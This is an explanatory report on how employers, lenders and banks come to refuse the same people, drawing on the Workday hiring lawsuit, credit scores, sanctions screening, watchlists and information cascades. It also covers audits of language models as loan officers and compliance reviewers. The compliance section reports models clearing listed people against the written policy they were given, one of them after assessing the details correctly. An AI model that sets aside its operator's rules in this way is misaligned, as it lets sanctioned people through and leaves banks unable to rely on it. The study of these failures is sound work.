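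One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with those in the job advertisement. A court order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* lists the labels the tool reports to employers: strong, good, fair, low, pending and unable to score. An employer that looked only at strong matches would also pass over applicants labelled pending or unable to score, even though those labels don't rate the applicant.

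The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint but allowed an amended one to proceed (Holland & Knight, 2025). In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* describes the proposed group as people who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and been denied employment recommendations. Workday objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the judge did not consider this a reason to separate the claims, because the plaintiffs alleged a common policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people.

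Workday lost two more rulings in June and July 2026. It first failed to get the claims under California law removed, and was then refused permission to appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. By September, the plaintiffs were asking to bring their claims as a class action, as reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026).

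On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features assessed them. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

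In the pymetrics study, models trained separately for different employers still rejected many of the same people, which is a reason for caution about that last argument. The study is not evidence that Workday's features also reject many of the same people, because those features use résumés and application records rather than games.

Workday says the plaintiffs' statements mention 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not, and that applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. If that is correct, much of the rejection and silence cannot have come from these features. But most job applications fail at any employer, and people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly have been rejected. It would be more useful to compare how often similar applicants succeeded at each group of employers.

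A long run of rejections is also weak evidence by itself that shared software caused them. Someone with an independent 3% chance of an interview at each of 100 employers has about a 5% chance of getting no interviews. Among millions of job seekers, many would get none even if the employers shared no software.

The court has not decided whether Workday's tools caused anyone's rejection. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

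## Credit decisions built on shared scores and files

Lenders can all refuse the same person without sharing software the way employers that use Workday do, because they look at the same records about that person. Most of the evidence on credit concerns conventional scores and the rules that lenders build on them. The studies of language models are simulations, and none follows real applicants from one lender's AI agent to the next.

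### The same file, the same score and similar cutoffs

A credit bureau collects records of people's loans, missed payments and bankruptcies and sells them to lenders. A credit score condenses one person's file into a number that predicts how likely they are to repay. Lenders use credit reports in nearly all consumer lending decisions, according to *Bad credit, no problem?*, a study of US bankruptcy records. Many lenders also use the same score. More than 75% of US mortgage loans used Fair Isaac's FICO score, according to Musto (2004) in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*. The score also gave lenders some legal protection, because it leaves out race, sex, age and other factors that US law forbids them to consider.

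Lenders often set similar minimum credit scores. *Invisible Primes*, by Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, gives examples: 620 for the government-sponsored enterprises that back many US mortgages, and, for personal loans, 660 at Marcus and SunTrust and 680 at SoFi. An applicant with a score of 650 falls below all three personal-loan minimums.

Lenders that rely on the same score can all refuse the same applicants even if their cutoffs differ. Anyone who fails the lowest cutoff also fails every higher one, so the systemic exclusion rate, the share of applicants refused by every lender, equals the refusal rate of the most lenient lender. Three lenders that refuse 20%, 30% and 50% of applicants would all refuse the same 20%, compared with 3% if their refusals were independent. Real lenders also consider income, existing debts and their own records, which probably lowers the systemic exclusion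 rate.

Mortgage lenders use the same credit scores and also consult the same government automated underwriting systems, which do not take race into account. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found that these systems approve minority applicants less often than white ones, and that observable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in lenders' denials.

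Some people lose out before they apply for credit. Card issuers use bureau files to decide who gets pre-approved offers, and Musto cites a figure of 3 billion offers a year. Someone whose file fails the usual criteria may get no offers from any issuer, without ever receiving a refusal.

Credit scores predict default, so lenders who refuse the same people are often right to do so. The refusals are a shared error if the applicant would have repaid, but researchers cannot observe how someone would have handled a loan that no lender made.

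### How one application affects the next

When someone applies for most kinds of credit, the lender requests their file from a credit bureau. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2019), calls this a hard inquiry. Other lenders can see the inquiry. According to myFICO, Fair Isaac's consumer website, it typically stays on the file for up to two years and counts towards the score for 12 months.

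The inquiry records that someone applied but not whether the lender refused them, so it lowers the scores of approved applicants too. But refused applicants collect more inquiries because they have to apply again. A lender that sees several inquiries and no new account might also guess that other lenders refused the applicant.

One more inquiry lowers most people's credit scores by less than five points on a scale from 300 to 850, although FICO notes that the drop can be larger for people with few accounts or a short credit history. Duarte and Fonseca (2026) measured the effect in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* using a rule that counts several inquiries within 14 days as one. They compared people who applied again just before the 14 days ended, and so had one counted inquiry, with people who had otherwise similar credit reports but applied just after and had two. The extra counted inquiry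 lowered scores by five points on average.

A five-point drop in a credit score matters only to someone near a lender's cutoff. Suppose a person with a score of 690 applies for personal loans one at a time, and each inquiry lowers the score by five points. After three applications the score is 675, below SoFi's minimum of 680. After seven it is 655, which is also too low for Marcus and SunTrust. A person who starts at 600 would be below all three lenders' minimums whatever order they applied in.

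Missing debt payments lowers a credit score far more than an inquiry does. *Life after (Soft) Default* (2023) estimates that falling 90 days behind on a debt lowers a person's score by about 100 points at first, and by about 40 points five years later. Lenders therefore agree mostly because of what is already in a person's file, and only slightly because of the inquiries that new applications add.

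Applicants can avoid some of the damage that credit inquiries do to their scores. FICO's newer scores treat all inquiries for a mortgage, car loan or student loan within 45 days as one, and older versions do so within 14 days. Pre-approval checks leave no mark that lenders can see. An AI agent seeking credit for someone would need to account for these rules, because thirty full credit card applications could lower the person's score before the last lender checked it.

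People with low scores also tend to have more inquiries. DeLuca, English and colleagues (2025) linked administrative records for the US population and found low scores and more inquiries among 25-year-olds who were Black or had grown up in low-income families. These groups may apply more often because lenders refuse them more often, or because they need credit more.

### What happens when a record disappears

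The best way to measure how much lenders depend on a shared record is to remove it and leave everything else about the person unchanged. Credit reporting laws routinely require such removals. In the United States, bureaus must delete a bankruptcy after ten years and most other negative information after seven.

Musto followed about 44,000 people whose credit reports showed a past bankruptcy, and compared the year the record disappeared with other years after the bankruptcy. The law determines the removal date regardless of what the person has just done, so a sudden change must come mainly from the missing record. Removal moved people who had scored between the 40th and 50th percentiles past another 19% of the population. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing, presumably because their files contained other bad news.

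Many separate lenders had been holding back because of one line in a borrower's file, and they responded quickly once it was removed. People with middling or relatively good scores gained about one extra bank card for every four people in the year of the removal and nearly one for every two in the following year. For those with the best scores in the study, total card limits rose by about $1,800 in the year of the removal.

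The old bankruptcy records did contain information about risk. In the years after the records were removed, the people they described fell behind on debts more often, and had lower scores, than their scores before the removal predicted. Musto concludes that the removal gave them credit they would not have received if lenders had known everything. However, the extra borrowing may itself have caused some of the later trouble.

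A record of missed payments can also lead to refusals outside lending. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, studied a change in when Sweden deleted these records. Until October 2003, registries deleted them at the end of the third calendar year after the default. From then on, they deleted each record exactly three years after registering it. The record of someone who defaulted in February 2000 was visible for three years and eight months, compared with three years for someone who defaulted in February 2001. The change made almost no difference for people who defaulted late in the year, so they served as the comparison group.

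One more year with a bad record reduced employment by 3 percentage points and annual wages by about $1,000. The effect on borrowing was only a quarter as large. Bos and colleagues attribute the lost jobs mainly to employers who checked the registry. Employers could see only whether a person had any missed payments, while banks could see how many. When the record disappeared, credit increased only for people with many missed payments, but employment rose about equally for everyone. This is probably because banks had already recognised people with few missed payments as lower risks, while employers had treated all past defaulters alike. If so, the most creditworthy of them lost jobs because the record employers saw lacked detail.

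This may not apply to every kind of record. In the US data, removing a bankruptcy record led to much higher credit limits but had no effect on employment or earnings. *Bad credit, no problem?* explains the difference by showing that the hidden bankruptcies still predicted trouble with credit but did not predict how people did at work. The Swedish sample also differed from the US one because it consisted of people who used pawnbrokers, and their records were three to four years old instead of seven to ten.

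Deleting records of defaults hurts other borrowers, because lenders can no longer tell them apart from people who defaulted. In February 2012, Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting existing defaults for anyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000), a group that made up 21% of adults. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, predicted each bank borrower's risk of default with and without the deleted records. Without those records, 61% of the borrowers looked riskier.

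People who now looked safer borrowed 11.7% more, and those who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months. The people harmed were mostly those who had no recorded defaults but otherwise resembled defaulters, in that they were poorer and took out smaller loans. The typical interest rate on small loans also rose by about 5 percentage points, from 26%. These estimates assume that borrowing would have followed the same trend in all groups without the law, an assumption that fits the figures from before 2012.

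A smaller change in the US had a similar pattern. When credit bureaus there dropped public records other than bankruptcies in 2017, people whose records were removed became 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card after a year. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* finds that, among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from the parts of the market where the records had been common. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022), in *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, estimate that removing bankruptcy records brings large benefits to people who have been bankrupt, at a modest cost.

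After the deletion in Chile, lenders still changed their decisions together, though in a new direction, because they had all lost the same information. A deletion rule also applies to the bureaus but not to the lenders. Musto notes that a card issuer could apparently still refuse someone over a 12-year-old bankruptcy recorded in its own files. An AI agent that kept past applications or searched other sources could find the same record, and the person would lose the benefit of the rule.

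### Scores that are wrong about the same people

None of the deletion studies was designed to count creditworthy people whom every lender refuses. Blattner and Nelson (2021) come closer in *How Costly is Noise?*, which examines for whom credit scores are least accurate. They combined credit files for 50 million Americans with data on mortgages and the borrowers' backgrounds. To learn about people whose mortgage applications had failed, they checked whether those people later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

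One study found that VantageScore 3.0 was 7% to 9% worse at separating future defaulters from others among minority or low-income applicants. In the study's model of the mortgage market, the standard deviation of the random error in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants.

The gap in accuracy came mainly from the credit files rather than the scoring models. Differences in what the files contained, such as how many loans they covered and how far back they went, explained about half of the gap. Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed it, even with advanced machine learning and hundreds of variables. Lenders with different models would therefore have much the same difficulty with a thin file. Thin files also tend to stay thin, since a person who cannot borrow has no repayments to report.

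Blattner and Nelson estimate that if scores were equally accurate for everyone, the gaps in approval rates would shrink by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had wrongly rejected, judging by a better score. Blattner and Nelson estimate how risky such applicants are from loans made just before regulators examine banks' lending to local communities. Banks lend more freely at those times, so the loans show how borderline applicants perform.

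This affects how to interpret the finding that observable risk explains most of the racial gap in mortgage denials, because the credit score is one of the measures of that risk. Comparing applicants with equal scores can show whether lenders treat them alike, but not whether the scores were accurate.

A better formula can still correct some errors. In *Credit Scores* (2024), people who went on to default ranked about 7 percentiles lower under the study's own model than under a standard credit score. Lenders that all used the standard score would have rated many of the same people too highly.

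Researchers can also find errors by examining loan profits. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from one US online platform and found that the platform's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. This method works for people who received loans but reveals little about those the platform turned away, and data from one platform cannot show whether others made the same errors.

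Even repayment records can mislead, because a low score may help cause the default it predicts. Duarte and Fonseca found that one extra counted inquiry raised default over two years by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier serious problems on their files, but had no effect on people with clean files. For the first group, they estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. If every lender charges someone more because of a low score and that person then defaults, the lenders will seem to have been right. A company that judges its score by how well it separates defaulters from other borrowers has no reason to prevent this.

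### Lenders that use other data

If lenders refuse the same people because they rely on the same credit files, a lender that also uses other information should accept some of those people. Di Maggio and colleagues tested this on a US lending platform that adds education, employment and other information to the usual credit data. They compared the platform's decisions with those a traditional model, built for reports to regulators, would have made on the same applicants. The traditional model would have made rejection 70% more likely.

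The journal version of *Invisible Primes* reports that the platform approved 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models would reject. The people who gained most had short credit histories and low scores but a low risk of default, and most of their gain came from the extra data. A more sophisticated model mainly helped applicants with fuller credit files. This agrees with Blattner and Nelson's finding that better formulas do little for people with thin files.

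The study can show whether the traditional model was wrong to reject these borrowers, because they received loans and their repayments are known. They also did better financially afterwards, and the platform earned higher returns. The evidence about the other 70% to 85% is much weaker. The extra data may have confirmed that they were poor risks, or the platform may have repeated the traditional model's mistakes. One of the three researchers works for the lending platform Upstart, and the study uses a model's predictions for comparison, not refusals by actual competitors.

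A second source of data gives applicants another chance only while some lenders use it and others don't. If all lenders bought the same education and employment records, people with unusual careers could become the new group that they all misjudge.

### Language models as loan officers

Audits of language models in lending have mostly tested whether a model treats racial groups differently. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, gave models real US mortgage applications with the applicant's race and credit score changed at random. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical files.

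The 2025 version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, covers eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI and finds similar patterns across them. To have the same chance of approval, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher on average, which is ten times the effect of one credit inquiry. Telling the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, to "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

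Bowen and colleagues also checked the baseline model against real loans. When it was not given the borrower's race, its suggested interest rates were close to those of real lenders and helped predict who would fall behind on payments. It gave the most weight to the credit score. Agents built on different models could therefore still refuse the same people because they all use the same score, and some of that agreement would be justified. The racial gap was not justified, since Black and white borrowers in the data fell behind at similar rates.

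Models do not always have the same bias. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) gave several models the same simulated mortgage applicants. With two Llama 3.1 models and Mistral v0.3, the racial gap in interest rates was at least as large as the paper's benchmark of 0.131 percentage points, which comes from an earlier study. With a simple prompt, Command R's gap was much larger but favoured Black applicants. An applicant who did badly with one model might do better with another.

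The most recent comparison, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found no clear racial gap. It tested five current models on 12 invented credit files, each shown under 40 pairs of names that suggested different races and genders. Whether the models rated, approved or ranked applicants, no difference between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Across the whole study, which also covered hiring and medical triage, being listed first in a ranking task mattered about as much as any demographic signal. An error caused by list order would not recur for the same person at every lender unless every lender listed its applicants in the same order.

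Newer models may be less biased, but 12 invented files are also a much narrower test than real applications. Fair decisions also may not mean that a model is unbiased. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage prompts with racially associated names and found bias in the internal workings of models whose decisions looked fair.

These audits compare several models on the same applicants, but they report differences between groups rather than how often the models refuse the same person. Vohra and Ravikiran's five models approved 56% of credit applications on average. If each refused 44% independently, all five would refuse about 1.6% of applications. If they always agreed, all five would refuse 44%. A researcher could calculate the actual rate from the public raw responses, but the estimate would be rough because names made so little difference that the 480 applications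 amount to 12 separate cases.

Tests that more closely resemble an agent's work leave the same gap. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that firms have begun to use agents to assist human mortgage officers. The best models they tested scored 80.8% on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and models tended to treat non-English names as a sign that an applicant was foreign. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), teams of agents running on GPT, Gemini or Qwen models play a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower's advocate before a final review. The study traces where in this process applicants from different groups are at a disadvantage.

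If the applicants were invented, an overlap in refusals would not show whether they were risky or the models were wrong, because invented applicants never repay or default. A better test would run several models on past loans with known outcomes, like those Bowen and colleagues used, and count the borrowers who repaid but would have been refused by every model. This test would still leave out the applicants the original lenders turned down.

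## Compliance checks, watchlists and account closures

Banks also refuse customers for reasons that have nothing to do with repayment. The law forbids them to serve people on government sanctions lists of terrorists, drug traffickers and others, and requires them to watch for money laundering. Two banks with no software in common can turn away the same person because they follow the same rules, fear the same penalties and subscribe to the same databases. Most of the evidence concerns name-matching programs, shared lists and bank policies. The evidence on language models comes only from tests on invented customers and company names.

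### From a name match to a closed account

A sanctions check starts with a search for the customer's name in the lists. As Huyut (2026) describes in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, the software looks for similar names as well as identical ones, because names have many spellings, and raises an alert when the similarity passes a threshold. An analyst then compares the customer with the list entry. Under the policy Huyut used, the analyst may clear the alert only if the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the entry, or if the two names are different names rather than spellings of the same one. A different nationality is not enough. The analyst passes every other alert to an investigator.

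If the investigator confirms the match, the bank must freeze the money. If doubt remains, the bank can ask for more documents or decide that the account is not worth the risk.

Money-laundering checks also look for unusual payments. A US bank that suspects a crime files a suspicious activity report with the authorities and is not allowed to tell the customer. Pratt (2026) complains in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that US regulators let banks give other reasons for closing an account but do not require them to. A customer who never hears the reason cannot correct a mistaken entry before applying to the next bank.

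Almost all sanctions alerts concern innocent people, because so few customers are on a list. Suppose a bank has a million customers, ten of whom are listed, and its software flags all ten and 1% of the others. It produces about 10,000 false alerts and ten true ones, so 99.9% of the alerts are false. If analysts clear 99% of the false alerts and pass on every true one, investigators receive about 110 cases, of which about 100 concern innocent people.

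If those 10,000 people each apply to ten banks that use the same lists and similar software, each person will set off ten alerts. As with the ten lenders, almost nobody will be stuck at every bank if the analysts' mistakes are independent. But if all ten banks use the same AI model to review the alerts, the same 100 people could be stuck at every bank.

### Why banks prefer to refuse

A bank can face a heavy penalty for serving a listed person but usually loses only a customer's business by refusing an innocent one. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a study of software for matching names on sanctions lists, puts fines for compliance failures in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Banks can also face criminal proceedings if they seem to be helping terrorist organisations, according to the Ilford Recorder.

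Suppose an account would earn a bank $1,000 in total, and serving a listed person would cost it $10 million. In the example above, someone with an alert has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being listed, so accepting them without further checks has an expected cost of $10,000. The bank does better to refuse, although 999 of every 1,000 people it refuses are not listed. Investigating first would lose money if it cost more than $1,000. Other banks with similar costs would make the same choice, whatever software they used.

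Banks have a legitimate interest in being able to refuse customers. Thiruchelvam (2026), in *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say ‘no’, safely*, calls this a basic risk-management tool. Sanctions law is meant to make every bank refuse people under sanctions, since one careless bank could move their money. Refusal is unjust when it affects people who only resemble someone under sanctions, or whom a private database describes wrongly.

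### One entry, many refusals

World-Check is a subscription database that banks use to assess the risk of taking on a customer. Middle East Eye's *London mosque launches legal case to be taken off terrorism database* reports that 49 of the world's 50 biggest banks used World-Check. Thomson Reuters, which then owned the database, had placed London's Finsbury Park Mosque in the category "Terrorism".

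HSBC closed the mosque's account in 2014, and several other banks then refused to take it as a customer. The mosque did not subscribe to World-Check and learned of its profile there only in June 2015, from the BBC. The profile relied on press reports and allegations from many years earlier, before the mosque's reorganisation, according to the court statement in Inforrm's *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over “terrorism” allegation* (2017). The Baron's *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false 'terrorism' allegation* (2017) reports that Thomson Reuters withdrew the allegation and agreed to pay £10,000 in damages plus legal costs.

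The court statement also suggests why a bank might act on such an old allegation. World-Check gave subscribers "auditable proof of due diligence", meaning evidence they could show a regulator that they had checked. The same evidence would count against a bank that saw the word "Terrorism" and opened the account anyway.

The mosque only inferred that the profile had caused the refusals, and the banks could have read the old press reports themselves. Comparing listed organisations with similar ones that World-Check had left out would give better evidence. *Why did HSBC shut down bank accounts?* reports that HSBC also closed the accounts of a foundation's chief executive, his wife and their two teenage children, and that the bank would not discuss the closures with Oborne. After the settlement, 25 to 30 others who believed they were in the database contacted the mosque's lawyers, according to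 IBTimes UK (2017).

The cause of the refusal is much clearer in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. In 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit from a Nissan dealership in California. The dealership refused, telling him he was on the government's "terrorist list". TransUnion, a US credit bureau, had added an alert to his credit report.

The alert came from an optional product that TransUnion had sold to businesses since 2002. According to the court's opinion, reproduced by the law firm Severson, the product compared only first and last names with the US Treasury's sanctions list and labelled anyone whose name matched as a "potential match". Checking dates of birth as well would presumably have cleared many of these people. The dealership treated a potential match as a reason to refuse, much as an employer might pass over applicants whom a hiring tool labels "unable to score".

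The class action covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. In June 2021, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only people who had suffered concrete harm could seek damages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue* (2021), these were the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, and any business that bought the product and checked their credit would have received it.

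The figure of 1,853 is the number of reports sent, not refusals. Even in Ramirez's case, the couple bought the car the same day, in his wife's name only, according to the Federalist Society's account of the case.

MATCH, Mastercard's list of terminated merchants, directly records earlier refusals. Merchants need a bank or processor, called an acquirer, to handle their card payments. According to Tagada's *What Is MATCH List?*, acquirers must add merchants they have terminated for cause to the list and search it before approving new ones. An entry lasts five years and also names the people behind the business, so starting a new company may not help them.

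ChargebackStop's *How to Get Off the Mastercard MATCH List* explains that without the list, a merchant whose account one acquirer had closed could reappear at another with the same problems. The 14 reasons for an entry include fraud and excessive chargebacks, in which card payments are reversed. But most mainstream acquirers reject listed merchants whatever the reason, according to the payments company Luqra. Some specialised processors will accept them, with higher fees, larger reserves and limits on sales. A systemic exclusion rate would count these merchants as served and so miss the worse terms. These claims come from payments firms and trade websites, which do not measure how often acquirers refuse.

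World-Check and MATCH call for different remedies. The mosque's World-Check profile may have been a shared cause of the banks' refusals, and it would have remained visible to other banks even if HSBC had reopened the account. A MATCH entry passes one acquirer's decision on to others, so a merchant's best hope is the processor that closed its account, which can ask for a mistaken entry to be removed. Mastercard has no formal appeals process, according to CardPaymentOptions.

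### When banks avoid a whole industry

Banks can also refuse whole industries without consulting a list of names. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, examined the policies of the nine largest. In its preliminary findings, OCC (2025) described these restrictions between 2020 and 2023:

| Industry | How many of the nine banks restricted it | Main reasons the banks gave |
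|---|---|---|
| Arctic oil and gas | Most | Environmental commitments |
| New or expanded coal mines and power plants | Most | Protests, headlines and damage to reputation |
| Private prisons | Most | Appearing to profit from imprisonment |
| Tobacco and e-cigarettes | Many | Bad publicity and activist attention |
| Cryptocurrency and other digital assets | Many | Financial crime |
| Firearms | Several | Divided public opinion and gun violence |

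The banks had similar policies because they faced similar public pressure, and many had published their environmental policies, so competitors could read them. This did not require a shared algorithm. Concern about financial crime is part of a bank's legal duties, but a bank that objected to lawful activities "contrary to [the bank's] values" was making its own judgement.

The findings do not show how many companies went without a bank. The OCC counted a requirement for extra approval as a restriction, so some companies may have got their loans after a delay. A company that most of the nine banks refused could still have been accepted by one of the others, or by a smaller bank outside the review. To measure systemic exclusion, the OCC would have had to track individual companies across banks.

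The review followed President Trump's August 2025 executive order on fair banking. It concerned "debanking", which here means denying services to people because of their politics, religion or lawful business. The order requires regulators to identify banks whose policies encourage this, according to Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*. In October 2025, the OCC and another regulator proposed to stop criticising banks for reputational risks and to stop encouraging them to close accounts on political grounds. Regulators supervise many banks at once, so their disapproval can itself be a shared cause of refusals.

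The OCC published its main report on 14 October 2026, after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. It concluded that between 2020 and September 2025 all nine banks had policies that may have led them to deny or limit services for these reasons. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, called the report "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). Experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives behind the report and considered the risk to banks' reputations very real.

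Refusing customers now carries a risk for US banks too. The OCC considers debanking when it reviews licence applications and rates banks' service to local communities. The CFPB has also begun to act against the nine banks (*CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report*, Compliance Week, 2026), though it may lack the authority to go far (*CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*, Law360). Gould says that banks need not serve everyone but should judge each customer by objective, risk-based criteria. A bank can therefore still turn away someone whose name resembles a listed person's, for much the same reasons as before.

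Government policy can also push banks towards closing accounts. Banks abruptly closed the accounts of more than 20,000 US consumers in the months before June 2026, and experts interviewed in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) thought the banks were responding to the administration's immigration policies.

### Language models in compliance work

These cases show that using a different model for each bank's agent would not make the agents' decisions independent if they all had to obey the same rule or trusted the same watchlist entry. The cases cannot show how much a shared model would add to the correlation, because none of the refusals came from AI agents that shared one.

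Language models could also reduce the number of people who fall under suspicion. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested eight models from four companies on pairs of organisation names and street addresses. The four larger models produced 92% fewer false matches than the best conventional matching method and found 11% more true ones. In the example of a million customers, a 92% cut would leave 800 false alerts instead of 10,000, which is still 80 for every true one.

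The same test suggests that banks' decisions could become more alike if they used language models. With conventional matching, banks that set different thresholds can reach different decisions about the same name. The language models' scores were mostly close to 0 or 100, so moving the threshold between 80 and 95 made little difference. Banks that used them would lose this source of variation. Allen and Hatfield found negligible differences in accuracy between the models but did not report whether the models made mistakes about the same names.

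Huyut tested the next step, where an analyst decides which alerts to clear. He created 12,200 customers, including 1,200 based on real people on the British and EU sanctions lists. He gave three openly available models the same alerts and written policy, and compared their decisions with those of a simple rule that cleared anyone whose date of birth conflicted with the list.

| Reviewer | Innocent customers passed to an investigator (of 1,653 with alerts) | Listed people wrongly cleared (of 1,097 with alerts) |
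|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 298 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 206 | 21 |
| Qwen | 86 | 24 |
| Gemma | 7 | 17 |

The last column leaves out a few customers whose dates of birth Huyut's program had generated wrongly. The models had passed his planned safety test with these customers included, but no model passed once they were removed.

On these figures, innocent customers would benefit more from banks choosing an accurate model than from banks choosing different models. If three banks each used a different one of the models, at most seven innocent customers would be referred to an investigator at all three. The number would also be seven if all three banks used Gemma, compared with 206 if they all used DeepSeek.

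Using different models would also help people who really are under sanctions, since they need only one bank to clear them by mistake. If all three banks used Gemma, 17 listed people would be cleared. If each bank used a different model, at least 24 would be cleared somewhere, and as many as 62 if no two models cleared the same person.

The true number is probably well above 24, because the models made different kinds of mistake. DeepSeek treated small differences in dates of birth as conflicts, although the policy prohibited this. Gemma often took a misspelled or reordered name for a different one. Qwen usually assessed the details correctly but cleared the person anyway. Huyut does not report how many people were cleared by more than one model, but he has published all the answers, so another researcher could count them. Some mistakes do recur across models. Huyut notes that the language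 models in *OpenSanctions Pairs* also gave too much weight to small differences in dates.

The matching software, which ran before the models, let through more listed people than any of the models did. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200, and it missed 31% of those whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings. Banks that use the same matching software would all miss these people, even if their models differed.

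A more accurate model would leave fewer innocent people under suspicion, but each would look more suspicious. If Gemma's error rate were the same in the earlier example, investigators would review about 42 innocent people along with the ten listed ones, compared with about 1,800 under the date rule. One case in five would be genuine, instead of one in 180. A bank would therefore have more reason to refuse someone without a careful investigation, and if every bank used Gemma, the same 42 people would face that reaction at every bank. This is only an illustration, because Huyut's invented customers are not representative of a real bank's.

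Some mistakes could enter watchlist data before any bank runs a check. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models help decide whether entries on different watchlists refer to the same person. Two systems assess each pair independently, one as an analyst and the other as a sceptical reviewer, and any disagreement goes to a human. If both systems wrongly treated two people as one, as the shared errors in earlier tests suggest they might, an innocent person could be linked to someone else's sanctions record at every bank that used the data.

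From July 2027, EU law will require meaningful human intervention when banks use AI to decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer. Huyut recommends that people review a sample of the alerts a model clears, because a bank risks breaking sanctions if the model clears one wrongly. That review would do little for innocent customers whose alerts the model does not clear. They depend on the investigator at the next stage, and on the bank being willing to pay for an investigation when refusing them would be cheaper.

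## Whether one agent's refusal leads others to refuse

Two banks that consult the same watchlist can refuse the same person without knowing about each other's decisions. Refusals can also spread if an agent learns that another agent has refused someone and counts this against the person. Mathematical models show that this can happen even when every agent reasons sensibly. In experiments, language models sometimes follow one another, but the agents were recommending songs, naming cities or trading shares, not deciding whether to accept an applicant.

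### How a cascade starts

An information cascade begins when it is reasonable for a decision-maker to copy earlier decisions regardless of its own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who is unsure of the paper's quality and learns that another journal rejected it has a reason to reject it too. The next referee, who learns of two rejections, has a stronger reason.

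In the basic model, decision-makers act one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones decided but not why. Suppose the decision-makers are lenders' agents, half of all applicants are suitable, and each agent makes an independent check that is right 70% of the time. An agent refuses anyone who is more likely unsuitable than suitable, and picks at random if the evidence is evenly balanced.

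The first agent follows its check. If it refuses, the second agent also refuses when its own check is unfavourable. When its check is favourable, the evidence is balanced and it refuses half the time. The first two agents therefore both refuse 59.5% of unsuitable applicants (0.7 × 0.85) and 19.5% of suitable ones (0.3 × 0.65). After two refusals, an applicant with a favourable third check is still 57% likely to be unsuitable, so the third agent refuses whatever the result of its check. The fourth agent can work this out, so it learns nothing new from the third refusal. It is in the same position as the third agent and refuses too, as does every agent after it.

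| Ten agents | Suitable applicants whom all ten refuse | Unsuitable applicants whom all ten refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks, decisions hidden | 0.0006% | 2.8% |
| Independent checks, decisions visible | 19.5% | 59.5% |
| One shared check | 30% | 70% |

Making the decisions visible removes most of the protection that independent checks give to suitable applicants. It also stops most unsuitable applicants from finding a lender just by applying often enough, so lenders have a good reason to want the information.

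Cascades are easy to break because they rest on so little evidence. An applicant is 75% likely to be unsuitable after two refusals, and still 75% after a hundred. An agent whose own check was more than about 75% accurate would follow that check and could approve the applicant. Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider decision-makers who can see the earlier evidence instead of the earlier decisions. A long enough run of favourable checks would then reverse the refusals, because each check would still add evidence. Lenders would therefore do less damage by sharing their findings than by sharing only their verdicts.

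### Counting one model several times

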